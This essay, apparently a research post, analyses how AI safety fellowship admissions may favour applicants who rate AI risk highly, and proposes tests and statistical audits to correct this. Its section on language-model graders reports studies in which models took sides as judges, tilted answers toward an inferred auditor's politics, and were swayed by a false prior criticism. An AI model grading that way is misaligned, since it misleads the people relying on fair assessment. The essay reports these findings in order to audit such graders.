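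Short written versions of the Ideological Turing Test may be too easy. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, half of them truthfully. Another 746 people tried to spot the fakes and did no better than chance, even when the writer claimed to belong to their own party. People who identified strongly with one party imitated the other as well as moderates did. A test that nearly everyone passes causes hardly any skew, but it also does little to help the organisation choose between candidates.

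Other experiments found that imitators did worse. In a 1972 experiment described by Econlib, supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides, and each group rejected more of the statements its opponents wrote for it. In Mike Yeomans's *The straw man effect* (2022), Americans described the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare. According to Experimental History, they were not good at posing as the other side. The results may differ because of the subjects or the tasks, since listing arguments is different from writing a personal statement.

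AI risk is less familiar than party politics, so the test might separate applicants better, but some of the difference would reflect how much they have read. Caplan expected to beat Krugman because economists learn Krugman's views in their courses, whereas Krugman would have to learn libertarian views in his spare time. Similarly, believers in AI risk hear casual doubts from friends and colleagues, while doubters mostly have to look for the detailed case for risk. Brand and colleagues found no evidence that people who said they read more about a topic were more likely to pass, but Brexit and vaccines were already familiar topics in Britain. Giving all applicants the same reading and asking them to write for both sides would remove much of the believers' advantage. The organisation would also not need to ask which side they are on.

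Graders should not know the applicant's real view. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), Ilya Somin describes trying to write as a liberal and convincing fewer than half of the readers who responded. He thought this was partly because readers already knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard.

Applicants can also use AI to answer written versions. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection tool flagged at least one answer as AI-generated for 37% of the applicants it checked. The tool can wrongly flag people who use AI only to correct their English, but any current model can write a plausible case for either side. Caplan's version, with an hour of live questions, would be harder to fake. It would also take an hour of several people's time for each applicant, so it makes sense only for a shortlist. A shorter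 version would give applicants 15 minutes to read a text and five to defend it aloud.

### Asking what applicants would do

An organisation that needs people who will act on their conclusions can ask, "If you became convinced that the risk was 30%, what would you change in the next year?" Someone who doubts the risk is that high can still answer honestly, and the answer shows whether the arguments could change what they do, which a risk estimate does not show.

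Asking applicants what they would do if they became convinced that the risk was high favors believers, who can describe what they have already done. Doubters have to imagine it, and "I would spend a few months checking before I changed careers" may sound less committed than "I would resign tomorrow", although it is probably more truthful. Assessors should therefore also ask what applicants would change if they became convinced that the risk was 0.01%, so that believers have to imagine something too. They can give marks for specific, realistic steps and for treating the two cases consistently, without rewarding dramatic answers.

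Hypothetical promises are easy to make, and nobody seems to have tested whether answers like these predict what fellows later do. Questions about small, checkable commitments may work better. A student group's *AI Safety Fellowship Application* asks how much money applicants would hypothetically wager on attending at least four of the six weeks. The answer doesn't depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is, though richer students can name larger sums more comfortably. A designer could instead ask about reliability in past courses or jobs. Conduct questions are best kept for programmes that exist to change careers and for jobs in which nobody will supervise daily decisions.

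### A poor question and a better one

One question on the same student form is, "What emergent risks from AI do you think are most important to address?" For reference, the form includes two overviews of AI risk, one of them from the Center for AI Safety, an organisation that warns about extinction. Someone who believes some of these risks are large can answer as intended, but someone who thinks none of them is must either say so, and appear not to have answered, or choose one insincerely. Scoring the answer against a reference ordering, as MATS did with its own ranking question, makes the problem worse because people lose marks for disagreeing.

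A better version combines the two-sided task with parts of the ideological Turing test and the conduct question:

> Read the two passages, each about 400 words long. Passage A argues that AI will probably cause a catastrophe before 2100. Passage B argues that this is very unlikely. For each passage, (1) summarise the argument in up to 80 words, in terms its author would accept; (2) identify its weakest step and explain the weakness; and (3) describe something we could observe in the next five years that would make its conclusion more likely, and one thing you would then do differently. Please don't tell us which conclusion you accept. Your view will not affect your mark.

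Assessors mark each part from 0 to 2 for each passage, which gives a maximum of 12.

| Part | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Misstates the conclusion or the main reason for it | Gets the conclusion right but leaves out or adds a step | A supporter would accept it as accurate and complete |
| Weakest step | Objects only to the conclusion, or names no step | Names a step but doesn't explain why it is weak | Explains why the reasons given do not support the step |
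| Observation and action | Says that nothing could matter, or gives an observation nobody could make | Gives a relevant observation or a realistic action, but not both | Gives both and connects them |

Assessors give no marks for length, technical vocabulary or expressions of concern. "I don't find this convincing" and "I can't see anything wrong with this" both get 0 for the second part, whichever passage they are about. A two-sentence answer can get full marks. For the high-risk passage, someone could write, "The system pursued a long-term goal because the testers gave it one. That doesn't show that such goals arise on their own."

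To pass, an applicant needs at least 8 marks in total and at least 3 for each passage. Someone who gets 6 for the passage they reject and 2 for the one they accept fails, whether they are a believer or a doubter.

If two assessors each spend ten minutes on an answer, marking 600 applicants takes 200 hours of assessor time. The programme also has to supervise the task or follow it with live questions. A small programme could use the task only for a shortlist, but the method for choosing the shortlist would need the same care. No one has tested the format in admissions, so a designer should run it alongside an existing screen before relying on it.

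### Paying people to read, and finding people who were not looking

Doubters have less reason to spend time on the arguments, and a payment can make up the difference. In the earlier example, someone who put the risk at 1% expected 20 hours of reading to bring a benefit worth 10 hours of their time. A payment worth another 10 hours to them would make the reading worthwhile.

A long application can also skew the pool, because a person who doubts that the work matters is more likely to give up partway. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes spending 35 to 40 hours on an application, including 20 to 25 on essays for nine streams, and suggests that 24 hours in total would have been enough for most similar applicants. Paying 200 shortlisted applicants $40 an hour for a three-hour task would cost $24,000. The programme should pay the same whatever people conclude, and tell them so, or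 some will write what they think the organisers want to hear.

The best evidence that payment works comes from forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 2022 tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. In the institute's later project, paid sceptics studied AI risk at length and hardly changed their estimates. Payment therefore got sceptics to engage with the arguments without endorsing the conclusions, although these sceptics were unusually interested in this kind of work.

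Paying applicants does not help a programme reach people who never apply. To reach them, it can recruit through machine-learning departments, general research conferences and professional societies, with an advertisement that describes the work, the pay and the skills. AI Impacts did something similar when it invited researchers to a survey on the future of AI progress without mentioning risk. A programme should not hide its purpose, and could not do so for long, but people who learn that purpose after becoming interested in the job may be more varied than people who searched for "AI safety fellowship".

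Broader recruitment brings in more applicants who are unsuitable or who turn down offers, so each entrant costs more to recruit. The student group's form also asks how applicants found the programme, such as through a class, a flyer, a friend or Discord. A programme that asked this and collected risk estimates, without showing the estimates to assessors, could learn which channels bring in doubters.

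### Who marks the answers

Mixed panels help because opposite preferences offset each other. Suppose every grader gives 4 extra points to answers that agree with them. If all four graders on a panel are believers, believing applicants gain an average of 4 points over doubters. With three believers and one doubter the advantage is 2 points, and with two of each it is zero. Adding one doubter halves the advantage only if the panel averages its marks before discussing them, because the three believers can persuade the doubter to change marks during a discussion.

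A safety organisation may struggle to find sceptics on its staff who know the subject well enough to mark answers, so it may have to pay outsiders, such as academic machine-learning researchers. MATS used language models to score written material against rubrics for summer 2026, but AI graders do not remove the need for sceptics, because a model can also be biased. Kauk found that models estimated the existential risk from AI at about 10%, twice the median among AI researchers. A designer can check for this bias by giving the model pairs of answers that differ only in their conclusion.

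Graders should also not see the applicant's name, referees or risk estimate. This is practical, since MATS already uses double-blind review of fellows' project milestones, alongside mentors' endorsements, to decide who continues into its six-to-twelve-month extension. Blind marking works badly with open essays about AI risk, because the answer usually reveals the estimate, but much better with questions that don't ask for a conclusion. Mixed and blind marking take little effort compared with the other changes, and almost any programme could use them.

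### Admitting people in bands

The organisation in the opening example could ask for risk estimates on the application form and admit the top 16% of each group. It would then take 96 doubters and 64 believers, the same total of 160, and the entrants' average risk estimate would be 9.2%, the same as the pool's. Because the two groups are equally able, this would also be fair to individuals. If the groups differed in ability, admitting the same share of each would hold equally able people to different standards.

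Real estimates vary within each band, so some skew remains. In the illustrative pool used earlier (median 5%, σ = 1.5), a screen with a correlation of 0.3 that admits one in ten raises the log-odds average from 5% to about 10%. Splitting the pool into two bands at its median and admitting one in ten from each would bring the entrants' median back to 5%, but their log-odds average would still be about 7%. With four equal bands, that average would be about 6%.

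Bands also give believers a reason to lie about their estimates. The interview still favours believers, so the pass mark has to be lower in the doubters' band. Suppose interview marks are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. A believer who tells the truth has a 16% chance of admission. A believer who claims an estimate of 2% faces the lower pass mark and has a chance of about 35%. Doubters gain nothing by lying, because claiming 20% would cut their chance to about 5%.

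This is the result if 100 of the 400 believers lie and the organisation admits 16% of each band as it appears on the forms.

| | Everyone is honest | 100 believers claim 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters admitted | 96 | 81 |
| Believers admitted | 64 | 79 |
| Entrants' true average | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| Entrants' average according to the forms | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Pool's average according to the forms | 9.2% | 7.4% |

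The skew has partly returned, but it does not appear in the organisation's records. Honest doubters lose places to applicants willing to lie about their estimates. Interviewers might catch some of the lies if they saw the forms, but knowing each applicant's estimate could bias their marks. Keeping the use of bands secret would be dishonest and would probably work only once. Applicants will answer more truthfully if the organisation promises not to use their risk estimates for admission and keeps the promise. Bands are safer when they are based on something harder to fake, such as an applicant's discipline or recruitment channel, though these match risk estimates less closely.

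### Drawing lots above a bar

A lottery among everyone who clears a bar reduces the influence of assessors' preferences, because a slightly higher mark makes no difference above the bar. The size of the effect depends on where the bar is set. This table shows the opening example with the same interview, the same assumption about marks and 160 places.

| Applicants above the bar | Entrants' average estimate |
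|---|---|
| 160 (no lottery) | 13.3% |
| 200 | 12.9% |
| 320 | 12.1% |
| 800 | 10.0% |
| 1,000 (lottery among everyone) | 9.2% |

A lottery therefore removes most of the skew only when the bar is low, but a low bar also admits the most people who would do the work badly. How much ability the lottery loses depends on how well the marks predict performance. MATS concluded that applications can at best identify people unlikely to succeed, and that fine ranking within the top fifth "is largely guesswork". This supports a lottery among the top fifth, which would lose little ability but, at these admission rates, would barely change the average estimate. MATS also found that streams almost never ranked people in the bottom 30% of those who reached them, so a very low bar would waste places.

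Applicants may resent losing a place by lottery, and mentors who choose their own fellows may refuse to take part. A lottery is most defensible for large introductory courses, where the admission standard can be low and one weak participant does little harm. For a fellowship with one mentor for every one or two fellows, it works better for settling near-ties.

### Selection before the application

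With a perfect screen, the organisation's entrants in the opening example would have an average risk estimate of 9.2%. But suppose the 1,000 applicants came from 10,000 qualified people, of whom 9,000 put the risk at 2% and 1,000 put it at 20%, for an average of 3.8%. Then 40% of the believers applied, compared with fewer than 7% of the doubters, so most of the increase from 3.8% to the 13.3% average after the interview happened before the organisation read any applications.

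The organisation could try to match the 10,000 by admitting 144 doubters and 16 believers. That would mean accepting 24% of the doubters who applied and 4% of the believers, although the two groups are equally able. The organisation would also be assuming that the 600 doubters who applied resemble the 8,400 who did not, which is probably false. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and still applies to an AI safety fellowship may have unusually high hopes of making a difference, or may simply need a job. The doubters who think the subject is a mistake, and who might have the most useful objections, would still be missing.

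A criterion can only affect which applicants are selected. To change the decision of the other 8,400 people, who didn't apply, the organisation would have to change where it advertises, how it describes the work or what it pays.

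## How to test a screen for skew

A designer can do most of an audit by adding one question about risk estimates to the application form and hiding the answers from assessors. The audit compares applicants' risk estimates at each stage, and the pass rates of equally skilled applicants with different estimates. A programme can also test its graders before it opens, because that test needs no applicants.

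### Asking for the estimate

The question should specify the outcome and the date, for example: "What is the probability that, before 2100, advances in AI will cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity?" This is close to the question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey that Kauk put to language models, but the original had no date.

Applicants should type their answer as a percentage, with decimals allowed. A menu whose lowest option is "under 5%" would group answers of 0.1% and 4%, which are as far apart in log-odds as 4% and 63%. Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the analyst can count them as 0.1% and 99.9% and also report medians.

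The programme should ask for the estimate after applicants have submitted everything else, so that the question doesn't influence their essays. Someone with no role in admissions should store the answers under code numbers until all decisions are final. The programme should explain this to applicants, promise that the answer has no bearing on the decision, and let them decline to answer. It should also count refusals at each stage, because doubters may refuse more often.

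### Comparing the stages

Here are invented results for a fellowship with 1,200 applicants and 120 places. The standard deviation of applicants' estimates is 1.5 in log-odds.

| Stage | People | Median estimate | Shift from the previous stage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,200 | 5% | |
| Shortlist | 300 | 7% | 0.24 |
| Offers | 140 | 9% | 0.18 |
| Entrants | 120 | 10% | 0.08 |

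About half of the total shift of 0.50 happened at shortlisting, so the designer should look there first. The last 0.08 arose because people with lower estimates turned down offers more often. Changing the pay or the description of the work could affect that, but changing the interview questions might not. The programme should also compare the estimates of fellows who leave early with those of fellows who stay. If 15 fellows leave early and their median estimate is 4%, doubters may be finding the programme unwelcoming, though 15 people are too few to be sure.

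How many people an audit needs depends on the size of the shift it is looking for. Statisticians usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of equal size, each group needs about

n ≈ 16/d²

people, where d is the difference in standard deviations. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.)

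If a screen admits one applicant in ten and its marks correlate at 0.3 with risk estimates, the shift is 0.53 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 60 people in each group. At a correlation of 0.1, the shift is 0.176 and detecting it takes about 520 in each group. A cohort of 120 is therefore enough to detect the larger shift but not the smaller one.

Having many more applicants than entrants helps somewhat. With 120 entrants from a pool of 1,200, the audit would reliably detect a shift of about 0.24, enough to raise the median from 5% to about 7%. It would detect a shift of 0.176 only about half the time. With five such years of data, it could detect a shift of about 0.11. The analyst should compare each year's entrants with that year's applicants and then average the five differences, because news about AI can change everyone's estimates between years.

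### Comparing applicants of equal skill

To test for equal treatment, the analyst can split the same 1,200 applicants at the median estimate and compare the two halves' pass rates among people with similar skill scores.

| Skill score | Low estimates, admitted | High estimates, admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | 27 of 180 (15%) | 55 of 220 (25%) |
| Middle third | 10 of 200 (5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
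| Bottom third | 2 of 220 (1%) | 6 of 180 (3%) |
| All | 39 of 600 (6.5%) | 81 of 600 (13.5%) |

People with high estimates did have somewhat better skill scores. If equal scores had meant equal chances, they would have received about 64 places and the others about 56. The actual split was 81 to 39, so skill explains only about 7 of the 42-place difference. A fair screen would produce a discrepancy this large less than once in a thousand audits.

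This comparison also needs many applicants. With 600 people in each half and one in ten admitted overall, it reliably detects only gaps of about five percentage points or more, such as admission rates of 7.5% and 12.5%.

### Giving graders paired answers

If people who think AI risk is high pass more often than equally skilled people who think it is low, the graders may be favouring that conclusion. The designer can test this by giving graders pairs of answers that are equally good but reach opposite conclusions about AI risk. The two answers in a pair should have the same structure, length and number of sound points, and in a weak pair both should contain the same mistake. Someone who believes the risk is high and someone who doubts it should both check that the answers match.

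Each grader marks only one version of each pair, mixed in with ordinary answers. Half the versions a grader sees should conclude that the risk is high and half that it is low, so that harsh and lenient graders don't distort the comparison. The result is the average difference in marks between the two versions.

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, ran an early experiment of this kind on scientists. He asked 75 reviewers from a behaviourist psychology journal to referee a short paper on whether rewards reduce children's interest in an activity, and 67 replied. Every version of the paper described the same methods. Reviewers rated those methods 4.2 out of 6 on average when the results supported the behaviourist view that rewards do not reduce interest, and 2.4 when the results contradicted it.

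The paper also contained an accidental error, describing eight children as divided evenly into threes. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw favourable results pointed it out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unfavourable ones. A designer could plant a similar error in both versions of an answer and count how many graders notice it in each.

Mahoney also gave some reviewers a version with no results. Their overall recommendations averaged 3.4, about the same as for favourable results (3.2) and much higher than for unfavourable ones (1.8). This suggests that reviewers penalised disagreement more than they rewarded agreement. Abel, Robbett and Stone (2024), in *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring*, found a similar pattern among 1,088 Democrats and Republicans who made wage offers to workers based on short profiles. Participants offered 7.5% less to workers from the other party than to those from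 their own, but only 2.5% less to independents. Adding a third version that reaches no conclusion would show a designer whether a screen is penalising disagreement or rewarding agreement.

Choosing between candidates may turn a modest preference into a large advantage. *Academic Study Finds Political Animosity Now Exceeds Racial Hostility* (JBHE, 2014) describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans chose the scholarship candidate from their own party about 80% of the time, even when the other candidate had better credentials.

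Not every study finds such a bias. In *Do professors favor liberal students?*, Woodzicka, Boudreau and Hayne (2024) report that most earlier research on university marking found no political favouritism. In their own experiment, 98 professors rated the logic of a student's essay about dining-hall hours. Some saw a photograph of the student with pink hair and a nose ring, while others saw the student in pearls and business clothes. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. But with about 49 professors in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 standard deviations or more, and the essay did not argue for a political conclusion. Woodzicka and her co-authors also warn that professors may be guarded when an experiment states a student's politics openly, which is a good reason to hide the paired answers among real ones.

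A specific rubric may remove some of the bias. In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, David Quinn reports that he asked 1,549 teachers to mark a seven-year-old's story. The versions differed only in the name of the writer's brother, which was Dashawn to suggest a Black family or Connor to suggest a white one. On a vague scale, about 30% of teachers put the "Dashawn" version at grade level or above, compared with 35% for "Connor". When the same teachers used a rubric about how well the story recounted an event, about 37% gave each version a good mark. The rubric always came second and used a scale with fewer points, so it may not explain all of the improvement.

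Quinn also measured teachers' racial attitudes and found that they did not predict who marked unfairly. An organisation therefore can't rely on a questionnaire to find unbiased graders and should test the marks they give instead.

The test needs about 8/d² pairs, where d is the average gap in marks divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. On the 12-mark task proposed earlier, detecting an average gap of one mark would take 32 pairs if the gaps have a standard deviation of 2. Marking both versions in each pair once, at ten minutes an answer, would take about 11 hours. With the same standard deviation, detecting an average gap of half a mark would take 128 pairs.

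An advantage of one mark out of 12 can roughly double an applicant's chance of passing. If marks within each group have a standard deviation of 2.5, half of the applicants are believers, and one applicant in ten passes, then a one-mark advantage for believers means that about 13% of them pass, compared with 7% of equally good doubters.

### When a language model does the marking

For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to mark written material and, at the first stage, to reject applicants who clearly fell below the minimum. A biased model could therefore reject people before any mentor reads their work.

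Models' answers can lean towards particular conclusions about AI risk. In Kauk's study, 88% of answers named loss of control as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. More expensive models also gave higher risk estimates, with a typical model's estimate rising from 7.0% at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Upgrading the grader may therefore change how its answers lean, so a programme should repeat the paired test after every change of model.

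A model with an opinion may still mark fairly, but there is some evidence that models take sides as judges. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and political controversies. The models were often neutral when they answered the questions, less neutral when they judged other answers, and least neutral when they compared two opposing answers side by side. Radharapu and colleagues counted any unequal marks as taking sides, although one answer may have been better argued. A designer should therefore look at the average gap in marks across many pairs.

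A model's general political leaning may not predict how it will mark essays on AI risk. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, a 2024 study of reward models (models that score other models' answers during training), found that they scored left-leaning statements higher on climate and labour unions but right-leaning ones higher on tax. Models may also favour AI. When Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus changed only a job's title to an AI-related one in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%. Such a bias could raise marks for answers that describe AI as powerful or lower them for answers that describe it as dangerous. No published study seems to have tested model graders on essays about AI risk, so a programme has to test its own.

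The test should have the model score each answer separately, because forcing it to choose between answers can make it look biased when it isn't. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons between paired résumés. The usual forced-choice method made one group appear to win only 39% as often as the other, but the difference came from the format and the order of the résumés. Order affects better models less, but it still affects them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model changed 32% of its verdicts when the order of two answers was reversed, and one of the stronger models changed 14.7%. Adding more models to a panel helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes.

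Using many different texts is better than marking the same few repeatedly. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested whether models marked a text differently depending on which company's model they were told had written it. Anthropic's model scored texts 0.28 higher on average when the label named a rival, but it scored one text 0.77 higher. A designer who tested only that text would greatly overestimate the bias. Models are cheap to run, so these tests can be much larger than human graders could manage. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a study of racial bias, used 24,024 pairs of applicants for 6,006 real job advertisements.

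The designer should also test the grader with the exact instructions it will receive in the real selection. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models gave more right-leaning answers when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. A grader told that it works for an AI safety organisation might likewise give higher marks to answers the organisation seems likely to prefer. Running the test with and without the organisation's name would show whether it does.

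Notes from earlier stages can also influence a model's grading. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model judging whether another AI system had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but after reading a false criticism from an earlier "expert", it scored the work 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it. So graders should not see a previous assessor's comment that an applicant seemed sceptical.

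A grader that gives every answer the same mark would pass the paired test but be useless. The test should therefore also include answers of varying quality, to check that better ones get higher marks. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) does this for hiring, using 210 résumés with controlled differences in qualifications.

### What can mislead an audit

Applicants may give the estimate they think the programme wants, despite its promises. In the previous example of 600 doubters at 2% and 400 believers at 20%, the interview raised the average from 9.2% to 13.3%, a skew of 4.1 percentage points. If half of the doubters had claimed 10%, the measured averages would have been 11.6% and 14.8%, and the measured skew only 3.2 points. To check for this, the programme can have a random half of one year's applicants give their estimates anonymously and compare the two halves. It can't link the anonymous answers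 to admission decisions, so that year's audit will have less data.

Another common mistake is to compare only the people who got in. Entrants have similar marks, which weakens any correlation between those marks and other traits, an effect called range restriction. If marks correlate at 0.3 with risk estimates among all applicants, the correlation among the top tenth is only about 0.13. With 120 entrants, an analyst probably couldn't distinguish that from zero, and might conclude that belief had no effect on the marks.

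MATS's skills score shows how much the choice of group can matter. Among all applicants to the largest track, the score predicted which ones research streams would rank, with an AUC of 0.82. Among those who had passed the cutoff based on that score, the AUC was 0.68. The first figure is too high because people below the cutoff had almost no chance of being ranked. The second understates how well the score separates strong applicants from weak ones, because the cutoff had already removed most of the weak ones.

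Controlling for skill can hide a bias if the skill score itself rewards agreement. Suppose familiarity with AI safety adds five points to believers' scores, and 40% of people who score 70 get in, as do 60% of those who score 75. A doubter whose real skill is worth 70 then has a 40% chance, while an equally skilled believer scores 75 and has a 60% chance. Yet an analyst who compares people with equal scores will find no difference between believers and doubters. The skill score should therefore come from a topic-neutral task or from work that graders mark without knowing the applicant's views. If it comes from written answers about AI, it needs its own paired test.

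Estimates can also change after people join, because fellows learn new arguments and some may adjust their answers to match their colleagues'. An audit of admissions must therefore use the estimates from the application form, not ones collected at the end of the programme.

To study the change in estimates, the programme can ask fellows and waitlisted applicants for new ones at the same time. If fellows go from 10% to 15% while similar people on the waiting list go from 10% to 13%, news probably explains most of the rise. In log-odds, the fellows' estimates rose by 0.46 and the others' by 0.30, which leaves about 0.16 to attribute to the programme. A lottery for some places would make the comparison fairer because chance would decide who joined. Separating learning from social pressure is harder. Asking again anonymously a year after the programme might help, since people who had only said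 what their colleagues expected would have less reason to keep saying it.

### Reporting the results and correcting surveys

A report should give the exact question, the dates when people answered it, and the number of people and refusals at each stage. It should include the median and the average in log-odds, along with the shares below 1% and above 30%, because an average can hide the loss of nearly everyone at one end. It should also include the results of the paired test.

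A small audit may miss a skew that matters, so the programme should publish a confidence interval rather than just report that it found no skew. If 120 entrants from a pool of 1,200 have estimates averaging 0.15 standard deviations above the pool's, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.32. That range includes zero skew, but also a shift large enough to raise a median of 5% to about 8%. The programme should also decide on its analysis before looking at the data, so that it can't choose whichever comparison looks best.

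Pass rates can also help correct surveys of entrants on other subjects. In the example of 600 doubters and 400 believers, the interview admitted 60 doubters and 100 believers. If 30% of the admitted doubters and 70% of the admitted believers support a new law on AI, a simple count gives 55% support. But each admitted doubter represents ten applicants and each admitted believer represents four, so the analyst can weight their answers by 10 and 4. The weighted result is 46%, which equals support in the whole pool if the rejected applicants in each group had the same views as the admitted ones.

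That condition may well fail. If the interview admitted the doubters who sounded most like believers, giving them more weight makes their unusual views count for more. Weighting also works badly when a group has very few entrants. If the programme had admitted only 5 doubters and 155 believers, each doubter would have a weight of 120, and the 160 answers would be about as informative as 14 from a random sample of applicants. If it had admitted no doubters, there would be no doubters' answers to weight.

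Weights based on admission rates also cannot correct for people who ignore the survey. MATS warns that mainly engaged and successful former fellows answer its alumni survey. It could reduce that problem by weighting for traits it knows about every former fellow, such as the year they took part, but it cannot weight for enthusiasm it never measured. Weighting has the same limit for people who never applied.
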